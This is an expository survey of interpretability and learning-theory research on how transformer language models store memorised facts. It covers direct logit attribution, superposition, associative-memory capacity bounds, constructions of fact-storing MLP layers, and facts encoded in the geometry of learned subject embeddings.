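# How language models represent memorised facts alongside other predictive features

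## Facts, features and next-token prediction

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training on this task teaches the model a good deal about the world. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", for example, a competent model puts most of the probability on "France".

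A language model could complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" with "France" for several reasons. It may have stored the tower's location. The phrase "in the country of" makes country names more likely, whatever the subject. "France" also often follows "of" in ordinary text, and it is a common name regardless of context. All of these make "France" more likely, so the output alone doesn't show which of them contributed. Researchers in two fields try to separate them. Mechanistic interpretability reverse-engineers the computations of trained networks, and learning theory works out mathematically what training should produce.

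### From tokens to probabilities

The standard architecture for language models is the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it in a form that much later interpretability work has adopted. The model first uses a table to turn each token into an embedding, a learned vector that represents the token. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total kept at each position in the text. This total is a vector with hundreds of entries in small models, and it can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer takes the current total as its input and adds its own result. A layer can erase what an earlier layer added only by adding the negative of it.

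A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, takes the weighted average of their vectors, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. One set of matrices determines the weights, and another determines what information the head copies. For example, a head could copy information from "Tower" to the last "of", where the model predicts the next word.

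Next comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call the feed-forward layer. It processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the layer's output as a sum over neurons. Each neuron has a pattern, which the layer compares with the residual stream, and a nonlinear function turns the match into an activation. The neuron then adds its own output vector, multiplied by that activation, to the sum. This pairing of patterns with output vectors resembles a lookup table, which makes MLP layers a natural place to search for stored facts.

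After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

Only the differences between logits count. Add 5 to every one of them and the probabilities stay where they were.

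The residual stream is a sum, and multiplying by a matrix preserves sums. So the logits are a sum as well:

logits = (embedding + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs) × unembedding matrix

Multiplying out the brackets gives each component its own term, which lists how much that component raises or lowers the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Reading off one of these terms is called direct logit attribution, and it is the standard method in this field. The simplest term comes from the embedding, which reaches the unembedding without passing through any layer. This term depends only on the current token, so it can carry only bigram statistics, meaning how often each token directly follows each other token. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack".

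The sum is only nearly exact, because transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer and again before the unembedding. The classic version of normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. All of this except the division can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) explains that folding leaves one number per position, which multiplies every coordinate equally. The decomposition is exact if that number is held constant. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) gives the same decomposition for RMSNorm, the variant that Llama 2 and other newer models use.

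In a running model the number varies, because a component that adds a very large vector increases the standard deviation and so shrinks the contributions of all the others. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much prediction depends on this by removing the normalisation from every GPT-2 model in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). For GPT-2 XL, the largest, the prediction loss rose by only 0.03, and in the altered models direct logit attribution gives the exact direct effect. GPT-2 is small by present standards, but the result makes the approximation look fairly harmless.

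A more important limitation of direct logit attribution is that the contributions it adds up are not independent. A late MLP layer takes as input what earlier components have added, but the method credits the layer's output entirely to that layer and ignores the earlier components' influence on it.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally and that can affect its prediction. For example, one feature might be that the text is in French, and another that the current word ends a person's name. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it hard to define features strictly, and considered three definitions without committing to any. They hypothesised that features correspond to directions in the model's vector space, and that when several features are present, the vector is the sum of their directions,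 each multiplied by the strength of the feature. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

A vector with a thousand entries has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more than a thousand features in it by letting their directions overlap slightly. This is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look faintly active too. Interference is tolerable if the features are sparse, so that two of them seldom occur together, and if a nonlinear step can filter out the faint signals. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave a tiny network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the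 network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it began to store the others too.

Facts are well suited to superposition because each one is rarely needed. A fact about one athlete matters only when that athlete comes up, which hardly ever happens in a large body of text. Small networks do store single training examples in superposition. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) sketches how a model might recall a fact after reading "Michael Jordan plays". In this sketch, the first matrix of an MLP layer detects that a "Michael" feature and a "Jordan" feature are present together and activates a feature for Michael Jordan the person. That feature then leads to the associated facts, such as that he plays basketball. We should expect a trained network to be less tidy than this.

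### What has to be memorised

A fact of this kind has three parts: a subject (the Eiffel Tower), a relation (the country it stands in) and an attribute (France). The fact is memorised if the model has to store the association because general rules do not yield the attribute. In a series of posts on how language models recall facts, Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggested testing whether earlier examples help with new ones. In a pure memorisation task, they give no help beyond the base rates (how common each answer is overall). For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is of little use in working out Donovan Mitchell's team. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) draws a similar line between spelling, which has patterns to learn, and birthdays, which have none.

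Few real tasks are that pure. The Google DeepMind team describe a middle case, "memorisation with rules of thumb", using the example of English plurals. Adding an "s" usually works, but "children" has to be stored. Even the athlete task is mixed, because the last token of a name predicts the person's sport somewhat better than an uninformed guess. A model that answers correctly about an athlete may have stored the fact, made a decent guess from the surname, or both.

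Still, arbitrary facts cannot be derived from a rule, so a model has to store them, and this takes a minimum amount of information. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the information that a model retains from its training data into rules, facts that the rules do not determine, and excess memorisation, which is information about which examples happened to be in the training set, beyond what can be learned about the world from them. Its treatment of random facts builds on *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), which treats recall as distinguishing true claims from a far larger number of plausible false ones. Suppose that a model accepts every true claim and that its scores carry at most R nats of information per fact (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In the limit where true claims are a vanishing share of the total, it must then accept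 at least a fraction e^(−R) of the false ones. Keeping that fraction down to 1% takes at least 4.6 nats, or about 6.6 bits, per fact. A stricter threshold does not avoid this bound, because it also rejects true claims.

### Knowing a fact and quoting a text

Storing a fact is different from storing a passage. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) defines verbatim memorisation as reproducing a stretch of training text exactly, and factual memorisation as being able to give the content in entirely different words. Researchers usually test for verbatim memorisation by prompting the model with the start of a training passage. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) prompts with 32 tokens and counts the passage as memorised if the model then produces the next 32 exactly.

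A model can score perfectly on that test without having memorised the sequence. For example, "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3" has only one sensible continuation, which a model that has learned to count can produce without ever having seen it. The same can happen with common phrases. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example "The murder was committed by", which a model may complete with "John Doe" because that placeholder is so common. The paper's metric divides the probability of an ending after its own beginning by its average probability after beginnings drawn at random from the training data. A high ratio means that the model associates the ending with that beginning in particular. For the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55 and 90% of the sequences that the usual criterion counts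 as memorised failed this stricter one.

Counterfactual memorisation goes at the problem more directly, by asking how much worse a model predicts a text if that text is left out of training. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a text x as

mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

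where the score is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. Whatever a model could learn about x from the rest of the data appears on both sides and cancels, as *TRAP* (2026), a paper on the memorisation of private data, points out for a version with log probabilities. To estimate the two averages, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets, every model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was thus in the training set of roughly 100 models and missing from that of 300.

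Odd-looking texts scored highest. One news item set entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning models trained on it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than models that weren't. A report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. Two stock-option notices, nearly identical except for the company and the figures, scored below 0.04 because models could learn almost everything in one from the other. Very difficult texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them could not predict them.

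Hundreds of training runs are infeasible for a large model, so substitutes that need less compute matter. Tiwari and colleagues compared theirs with the counterfactual measure on 50 passages, using a small GPT-2 model, and found a correlation of 0.71. That is fairly strong, but the two measures could still differ considerably on a particular passage.

Counterfactual memorisation is also hard to apply to facts, because it is measured per document and many documents state a well-known fact. If one page about the Eiffel Tower is removed from the training data, the model will still learn from other pages that the tower is in France, so the removed page's score will hardly reflect that fact. Yet the model has to memorise the location, since no general rule predicts it. A low score may therefore mean either that the model learned a general rule or that it memorised the fact from other documents.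 Distinguishing the two would require withholding every text that states the fact.

Inventing the facts avoids this problem. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o write documents about fictional events, mixed them into ordinary web text at a rate of 5% and continued training several Llama and Gemma models on the mixture. They then asked questions that a model could not answer without having seen the documents. Answers improved least when the training text was a terse outline of the facts, and more when it consisted of varied documents such as news articles and blog posts. At rates of 50 or 100%, the models appeared to memorise the wording with no visible stage of generalisation. Memorising the wording and learning the facts therefore depend on different training conditions. However, some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with what the fictional documents were generally like, rather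 than knowledge of individual facts.

### Two reasons for the same answer

We can know what a model must store without knowing how much the stored part contributes to a prediction. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) sorts the words that a model might favour after "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" into two overlapping sets. Paris, iron and Gustave go with the subject (the Eiffel Tower), Pakistan, China and Sudan go with the relation (being in a country), and France goes with both.

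In a simplified example, the vocabulary contains only France, Paris and Spain, and each starts with a logit of 0. One source of information responds to the subject and adds 2 to the logits of France and Paris, whatever the question. Another responds to the relation and adds 2 to the logits of France and Spain, even if the sentence is about the Colosseum. Since e² is about 7.39, the subject source alone gives France and Paris a probability of 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 7.39 + 1), or 0.47, each. The relation source alone gives France and Spain 0.47 each. Together, the two sources give France a logit of 4 and Paris and Spain logits of 2, so the probability of France is 54.6 ÷ (54.6 + 7.39 + 7.39), or 0.79.

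| Sources at work | France | Paris | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Relation only | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Subject and relation | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Subject, counted twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The last row shows why the difference between the sources matters. Two copies of the subject source raise the logit of France to 4, as before, but they also raise Paris to 4. France's probability reaches one half, and further copies cannot raise it past that. In a full vocabulary, a second copy would help somewhat by lifting both France and Paris above thousands of other tokens, but it would never separate the two. Two different contributions that have only France in common do separate it from both of its rivals, although neither could pick it out alone.

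Chughtai and colleagues define an additive prediction by three conditions. Several components must each directly raise the correct answer's score, they must differ in what else they raise, and their sum must favour the correct answer even where single components do not. They included the second condition to exclude a model that only becomes more confident by adding two identical components. Their toy example is a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. The network could memorise the multiples of 6. Alternatively, one circuit could add 1 for every even number and another could add 1 for every multiple of 3, with a threshold of 1.5, so that only numbers with both properties pass.

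They also speculate that training might favour sums of this kind because the softmax keeps the loss from the wrong guesses small. Suppose each source in the example above adds 4 instead of 2. Each still promotes a wrong answer as strongly as the right one, so the subject source alone still gives France a probability of 0.50, but the two sources together now raise it to 0.96.

The arithmetic assumes both boosts without explaining how a network comes to store, in its weights, an association that makes "Eiffel Tower" boost "France", or how many such associations fit before they interfere with one another. It also leaves open how stored facts combine with other features that bear on the same token, which matters because Chughtai and colleagues found that some attention heads in real models had more than one function. Exact answers come mostly from networks small enough to analyse mathematically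 or inspect completely, which raises the question of whether the same theories hold in language models with billions of parameters. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was very unclear what would carry over from their own toy networks.

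## Theory: facts stored as sums of outer products in weight matrices

The simplest way to store an association in a matrix is an outer product. Let the unit vector v represent the subject of a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the unit vector u its attribute, such as France. Their outer product, uvᵀ, is a square matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th entry of u times the b-th entry of v. Multiplying this matrix by v gives u, because the dot product of v with itself is 1. Multiplying it by a vector at right angles to v, which could represent an unrelated subject, gives zero.

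To store N facts, add up their outer products:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_N v_Nᵀ

Researchers call such a matrix an associative memory. Teuvo Kohonen analysed this construction in 1972, and many papers call it Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. When one of the stored inputs, vᵢ, comes in, the matrix returns

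W vᵢ = uᵢ + (sum over every other fact k of uₖ × (vₖ · vᵢ))

The first term is the right answer. The rest is interference from the other facts, each of which contributes in proportion to the overlap between its input and vᵢ. Storing more than d facts in d dimensions therefore puts them in superposition and causes some interference.

The answer is the candidate whose output vector has the highest dot product with W vᵢ. These dot products correspond to logits, which a language model's unembedding computes in much the same way.

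### How large the interference is

Suppose that all the vectors are random. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.03 when d is 1,000. The score of a wrong answer j is a sum of roughly N terms of the form (uⱼ · uₖ)(vₖ · vᵢ). Each is a product of two such small numbers, so its size is about 1/d. The terms have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

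interference on a wrong answer ≈ √N ÷ d

With 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions this is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1. The right answer scores 1, give or take the same 0.1.

An error of 0.1 on one wrong answer would be harmless, but there are 9,999 wrong answers and the right one has to beat them all. The highest of N random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, which gives these figures for d = 1,000:

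| Facts stored | Typical size of a wrong score | Highest wrong score | Right score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 1 ± 0.10 |
| 40,000 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 1 ± 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 1.52 | 1 ± 0.32 |

With 10,000 stored facts, retrieval almost certainly works for all of them. With 40,000, the right answer scores highest on average, but its score varies enough that retrieval fails for a sizeable share of the facts. With 100,000, some wrong answer usually scores higher than the right one.

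### Why capacity grows with the number of parameters

The interference stays the same if N grows in proportion to d², the number of entries in W, so doubling d lets W store about four times as many facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proved that the plain sum retrieves every fact with high probability once d² exceeds N times some power of log N. A Hopfield network, the classic associative memory, stores only about 0.14d patterns in a matrix of the same size because it has to reproduce each pattern in full, whereas a language model only has to rank the right token above the others in a fixed vocabulary.

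The logarithm comes from the highest score among the wrong answers, which is √(2N ln N) ÷ d. Setting this score equal to 1 gives d² = 2N ln N. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that, for large d, no matrix can retrieve all N facts if d² is below this value, but some matrix can if d² is above it. The plain sum of outer products needs d² to be above 8N ln N. For d = 1,000, the two formulas give about 46,500 facts for the best possible matrix and 13,000 for the plain sum.

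To close this gap, Barnfield and colleagues store all the facts as a plain sum in most of the coordinates. They then find the few facts whose right answer scores barely ahead of or behind the other answers, and use a small reserved block of coordinates to give those facts extra weight.

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) derives the same scaling from a counting argument. An arbitrary matrix ranks the right answer first for a given fact with probability 1/N. If the facts were independent, it would get all N right with probability (1/N)^N, which equals e^(−N ln N). For a matrix that gets them all right to exist despite these odds, the number of adjustable entries, d², must grow like N ln N. The real limit approaches its theoretical value slowly, and at the sizes tested, trained matrices stored somewhat more than the formula predicts.

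A matrix that stores too many facts to rank every right answer first can still keep the right answers near the top. Barnfield and colleagues calculate that a matrix can store up to about 0.12d² facts, or 123,000 when d is 1,000, and still place nearly every right answer in the top 1% of candidates. They suggest that later layers could refine this shortlist. For example, a feature that favours country names might raise "France" to first place when the stored fact alone had ranked it lower.

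### Shared answers and unequal frequencies

The d² result for a single matrix assumes that no two facts have the same answer, but many landmarks, for example, are in France. Suppose that N facts are split evenly among M answers. Each of the N/M facts with answer j adds vₖ · vᵢ, which is about 1/√d, to j's score, without a second small factor to shrink it. Their total is about √(N ÷ (M × d)). For 10,000 facts with five possible answers in 1,000 dimensions, that is √2, or 1.4, which exceeds the right answer's score of 1.

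Interference stays low only if N is not much larger than M × d, so with only a handful of answers the capacity falls back to about d. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) analyses this regime without assuming that all facts matter equally. In its model, the frequency of an input falls with its rank x as x^(−α) (Zipf's law), and the error is the probability of getting a randomly drawn input wrong. A memory that cannot hold every fact therefore has to prioritise some of them.

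Weighting all the outer products equally works well until the number of facts approaches the dimension d, when the memory overflows and fails on common and rare facts alike. Weighting each fact by its frequency preserves the common ones, but with α = 2 the error falls only as d^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times the dimension. Storing roughly the d most frequent facts with equal weight and leaving out the rest gives an error proportional to 1/d. Apart from logarithmic factors, no other weighting does better with random embeddings.

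Training settings affect which of these weightings a model ends up near. When Cabannes and colleagues trained the matrix one example at a time, a small learning rate left rare associations unstored, while a large one stored them but could overwrite others.

### Why gradient descent produces outer products

Nobody has to write the sum into the matrix by hand. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, showed that gradient descent produces it when the embeddings are fixed and each input is a single token. For every pair of an input token and a possible next token, the gradient of the usual training loss contains the term

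(predicted probability − actual probability) × output vector × (input vector)ᵀ

Each training step therefore adds outer products to the weight matrix W, strengthening the pairs that the model underestimates and weakening those it overestimates. After any number of steps, W is a multiple of its random starting value plus a weighted sum of outer products.

Bietti and colleagues applied this to bigram statistics. They generated sequences from the character-pair frequencies in Shakespeare, except that in each sequence a few characters had a special successor that the model could learn only from the context. In their simplified two-layer transformer, a single linear feed-forward matrix could hold the general bigrams, with one weighted outer product for each pair. In this format, a common word pair such as "Barack Obama" and a memorised fact are both stored as an input vector tied to an output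 vector, so one matrix can hold both.

This result is weaker than it may sound, because once the vocabulary is larger than the dimension, the outer products of all possible pairs normally span the whole space of d × d matrices. Any matrix is then a weighted sum of them, so we learn nothing from finding that a trained matrix has this form. The informative part is the weights in the sum, particularly whether the large ones belong to true pairs.

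### Combining a subject with a relation

A fact depends on a subject and a relation together. But when a linear memory is given the sum of the subject and relation vectors, it returns the sum of its outputs for each alone. As Bietti and colleagues point out, it therefore cannot return an output specific to the pair. Nichani and colleagues found two ways for a one-layer transformer to overcome this limitation.

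In their task, a subject token and a relation token sit at random positions among noise tokens, and the model must predict the answer at the end. Every token has a fixed random vector, and each subject-relation pair has exactly one answer. They also assume that no two relations share an answer, as is true of presidents and capital cities.

One solution uses only attention. Each head responds to its own set of subjects and relations and ignores the noise. Given a subject, its matrices return the sum of all the answers that go with that subject under any relation. Given a relation, they return the sum of all the answers that relation can have. Only the correct answer is in both sums, so it scores about 2, while the next-highest answers score about 1. The example of France, Paris and Spain used the same arithmetic, which here forms part of a proof that the facts fit. The proof depends on the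 assumption that different relations have separate answers. If a person was born in Paris and works in London, both the subject and "place of birth" would raise the scores of both cities equally, and the two would tie.

In the other solution, attention only adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector, and the MLP layer looks up the pair. Because the MLP is nonlinear, it can give the pair its own output. It can also reduce interference by making each fact's contribution depend on a power of the overlap between inputs. Squaring, for example, reduces an overlap of 0.03 to about 0.001 but leaves the right input's overlap at 1. An MLP with m neurons, where m is commonly four times d, can then store a number of facts roughly proportional to m × d. Several facts can share an answer if m is at least about as large as the biggest such group.

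Either solution can reach perfect accuracy with a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of facts. When Nichani and colleagues trained small transformers on the task, the number of facts a model could learn rose linearly with its total parameters, across many model shapes. With 1,024 facts, models could make up for having fewer MLP parameters by having more attention parameters, and vice versa. Accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a model looked up the pair or added two partial lookups.

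### Learning from a limited number of examples

Even if suitable weights exist, gradient descent may not be able to find them from a realistic amount of data. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for a simpler task. The input is a sequence of L random tokens, one of which carries a special marker vector, and the model has to output that token's partner under a fixed one-to-one mapping. The token vectors are random and overlap. Training consists of three gradient steps, first on the output weights, then on the attention weights, and then on the output weights again.

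Vural and colleagues proved that the model succeeds when the useful signal in the gradient outweighs several kinds of noise, and that the quantities involved trade off by multiplication. One of these conditions, which comes from the random input weights of the MLP, is roughly

training examples × d × √m ≥ vocabulary size × L²

When this condition is the limiting one, doubling the sequence length requires four times as many examples or four times the dimension. On short sequences, the model can reach nearly the best possible capacity with little more data than it takes for every token to appear once, but long sequences require more data or a larger network.

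Any real training run takes far more than three steps. But Vural and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every method that uses only gradients from the untrained transformer, and models they trained to a low loss scaled similarly. So packing more facts into fewer dimensions seems to make them harder to learn, at least when the model has to find the relevant token first. Their task has no relations, so it doesn't show how well gradient descent learns to combine a relation with a subject.

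### More efficient MLP constructions

The guarantee that Nichani and colleagues proved for MLPs is loose. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reports that it allows the number of facts per parameter to fall short of the optimum by a factor of up to (log N)^11, where N is the number of facts. For 10,000 facts, this factor is about 40 billion, although the construction does far better in practice.

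Dugan and colleagues built an MLP from an encoder, which turns each input into a short code, and a linear decoder, which expands the code into a vector for which the right answer scores highest. This construction works for almost any set of embeddings. In their tests, it needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction.

Dugan and colleagues also noticed that a layer can sometimes select an answer better by outputting a vector other than the answer's own. Suppose two answers' vectors point the same way, but one has length 1 and the other length 2. Outputting the shorter vector gives the longer one the higher score. Outputting the negative of the shorter vector selects the shorter one, because it scores −1 for that answer and −2 for the other. They turned this idea into a measure of how easy a set of answer vectors is to tell apart. The measure predicted the number of parameters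 needed with an R² above 97%, both for their construction and for MLPs trained by gradient descent.

A follow-up paper, *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), returns to sums of outer products. Its construction multiplies the input by two random matrices, then multiplies the two results entry by entry, which approximates squaring the overlap between inputs. Each fact contributes the outer product of its answer's vector and its transformed input, and the output matrix is the sum of these products. A formula gives every weight, so no training is involved.

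The analysis centres on the decoding margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. A fact counts as stored if its margin is positive against every wrong answer. In the matrix with 10,000 facts above, the smallest margin for a typical fact is about 1 − 0.43, or 0.57. For random embeddings, Garcia and colleagues proved that the smallest margin over all N facts is at least

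1 − C × √(N ln N ÷ (m × d))

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal and the rest is interference. To keep the margin positive, m × d has to grow in proportion to N ln N. No design can improve on that rate if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits. The construction matches it in the number of parameters, but once their precision is limited it needs a further logarithmic factor in total bits.

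A positive margin is enough for correct recall when the MLP receives exactly the stored input. Inside a transformer, the MLP receives the output of an attention layer, which also contains traces of irrelevant tokens. Garcia and colleagues tested this by placing a trained, fact-storing MLP in a transformer block whose attention had to find a key among junk tokens. As they widened the MLP, it stored all the facts as soon as the smallest margin turned positive, but the whole block became accurate only once that margin was well above zero. An MLP storing as many facts as it can is therefore of little use inside a transformer.

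Inside transformer blocks, their best version needed 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than the construction by Nichani and colleagues. It fits its matrices to the particular facts by least squares, while the margin formula above applies to the version with random matrices. On its own, the best version needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent, and inside a transformer it needed up to 3 times as many.

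If an MLP stores only facts, replacing it should change the facts the model recalls and leave its other behaviour alone. Garcia and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer that had learned to use a frozen MLP storing which author wrote which book. They replaced the MLP with a new one in which 10% of the facts were changed, and did no further training. This achieved an editing score of 0.999, compared with 0.550 for AlphaEdit, the best existing editing method in the test. The score combines whether the changed facts took effect, whether the other facts survived and whether rephrased questions gave the new answers. After the swap, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2% on words unrelated to the facts.

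The main test used MLPs trained by gradient descent, but one built by formula also kept its score above 0.98. The comparison with AlphaEdit favours swapping, however, because the new MLP stores the entire fact set afresh, while AlphaEdit adjusts existing weights. The transformer had also learned from the start to rely on an MLP that contained only facts, and nobody has an MLP like that to remove from a pretrained language model.

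### From possible weights to trained weights

Together with the lower bounds, these constructions show that a layer can store facts at close to the best possible rate using only overlapping vectors. Superposition is therefore a credible account of how a model could hold so many facts. However, the constructions only prove that suitable weights exist, which is not evidence that trained models use those weights.

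Even the simplest trained memories differ from the plain sum. In the plain sum, the right answers' scores are high on average but vary widely, so a few facts fail while many others have a larger margin than necessary. In the single matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues trained, the right answers' scores cluster just above the level that the highest wrong answer tends to reach. Spreading the margin evenly lets the best matrix store nearly four times as many facts as the plain sum.

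*MLPs are Hebbians* proves that any MLP is exactly an associative memory on suitably transformed inputs. The theorem takes the MLP's own outputs as the stored answers and needs only a sufficiently varied set of examples, so it also holds for an MLP with random weights that has learned no facts. It therefore cannot show how a trained MLP stores facts. Garcia and colleagues limit their analysis to constructed MLPs in a single layer, and Nichani and colleagues left open how far larger models use similar associative memories.

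All the capacity results in this line of work also treat the embeddings as fixed and count only the weights that connect them. Real models learn their embeddings too, and *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the facts can then be stored in the subject embeddings instead.

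## Theory: facts stored in the geometry of learned embeddings

If a model learns its embeddings, a subject's vector can contain the subject's attributes, so the later layers only have to select the requested one. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a small transformer can recall facts this way, and found that gradient descent arrives at a similar solution.

Their task gives each of N subjects one attribute under each of R relations. Each relation pairs the subjects at random, one to one, with the same pool of N attributes. The same city can therefore be one person's birthplace and another's workplace, a case that Nichani and colleagues excluded by assumption.

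### Selecting one attribute from several

In the construction, every attribute has a code, which is a list of entries that are each 1 or −1. A subject's embedding consists of the codes of all its attributes laid end to end, one block per relation, followed by a 0. Suppose that relation 1 is birthplace, relation 2 is occupation, and codes have only three entries. If the code for Warsaw is (1, −1, 1) and the code for physicist is (−1, −1, 1), the embedding of Marie Curie is

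(1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 0)

A relation's embedding is all zeros except for the last entry, which holds the relation's number. Attention adds the two embeddings, so for a question about Curie's occupation the MLP receives

(1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 2)

The MLP now has to keep the second block and erase the first. It gives each block a penalty equal to twice the difference between the block's number and the last entry. This is 2 for the birthplace block and 0 for the occupation block. It then turns every entry v of a block with penalty p into

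ReLU(v − p) − ReLU(−v − p)

where ReLU, a common nonlinear function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. When p is 0, the formula returns v, whether v is 1 or −1. When p is 2 or more, both brackets are negative and the result is 0.

| Block | Entries | Output if the question is about occupation | Output if the question is about birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|
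| Birthplace | 1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1 |
| Occupation | −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Adding the two blocks gives the code for physicist in one case and the code for Warsaw in the other. The same MLP weights work for any subject whose embedding has this layout, and none of them are specific to Curie, Warsaw or physics. An MLP that works as a lookup table needs weights for each fact.

Ravfogel and colleagues describe the embedding as a superposition of attribute vectors, although in this idealised version the blocks occupy separate coordinates. The codes do overlap, but with 6 log₂ N entries per code, N codes can be chosen so that the dot product of any two is at most three quarters of a code's dot product with itself. The right attribute therefore always scores highest.

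### Where the parameters go

The resulting theorem states that a one-layer transformer can answer every question correctly with an embedding dimension of

d = 6R log₂ N + 1

and an MLP whose width grows in proportion to R log N. Each of the R relations takes up one code, and the extra 1 is the entry for the relation's number. A million subjects with ten relations need about 1,200 dimensions, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 60. Another version of the construction has no MLP and uses one attention head per relation, each of which copies its own block.

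This doesn't save much memory, because every subject still needs its own row in the embedding table. A million rows of 1,200 entries make 1.2 billion numbers for ten million facts. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the total number of parameters is similar to that of a lookup. Most of the parameters are now in the embedding table, however, which can reduce the computation needed to run the model. Fetching an embedding means reading a single row, while an ordinary MLP uses all its weights on every token.

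### Chained questions

The question "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" chains two relations. With N entities and R relations, each subject has R^k possible chains of length k, so ten relations and chains of length three give 1,000 per subject. Ravfogel and colleagues give two ways for a transformer with k layers to answer such questions directly. One keeps the embeddings short and looks up every step in an MLP, whose width must grow with N × R. The other stores the answers to all chains in the subject's embedding, whose dimension must grow with R^k log N. A counting argument shows that these requirements are close to unavoidable, although it leaves a gap for embeddings of intermediate size.

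Writing out the intermediate answers, known as chain of thought, removes the trade-off. Once the model has written the wife's name, that name becomes an input token whose embedding encodes who her mother is. Each step then involves only one relation, so one layer is enough for chains of any length, with a dimension that grows only as R log N + k.

In an experiment with 2,048 subjects, one-layer models that wrote out the steps were almost perfect on chains of length up to four, even with 16 relations. Models that answered directly did much worse as the chains got longer or the number of relations increased. This comparison is less clean than the theorem, because the direct models also had only one layer, whereas the construction uses k, and only the step-by-step models were trained on the intermediate answers.

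### What gradient descent learns

To test whether training produces such embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. As a control, they froze the input embeddings at random values and trained the rest of the model. With 16 relations, or 65,536 facts, the models with learned embeddings memorised every fact at 128 dimensions, while the control needed 512. The theorem guarantees success only at 1,153 dimensions, so trained networks store the attributes in far fewer dimensions than the construction does.

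They then fixed the number of relations at eight and varied the number of subjects, N, from 128 to 32,768. With learned embeddings, the smallest sufficient dimension, d, grew with the logarithm of N, as the theorem predicts. With frozen embeddings, it grew roughly in proportion to N when the MLP's width was fixed, and to √N when the width grew with d. We would expect √N growth from a lookup whose capacity grows with d².

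To find out what the embeddings contain, which these thresholds do not show, the researchers fitted a linear map for each relation from subject embeddings to attribute vectors and tested it on held-out subjects. Because the facts are random, a held-out subject's attribute cannot be inferred from other subjects, so a correct reading has to come from its own embedding. The maps were almost perfect wherever the model had enough dimensions, but did no better than chance in the control.

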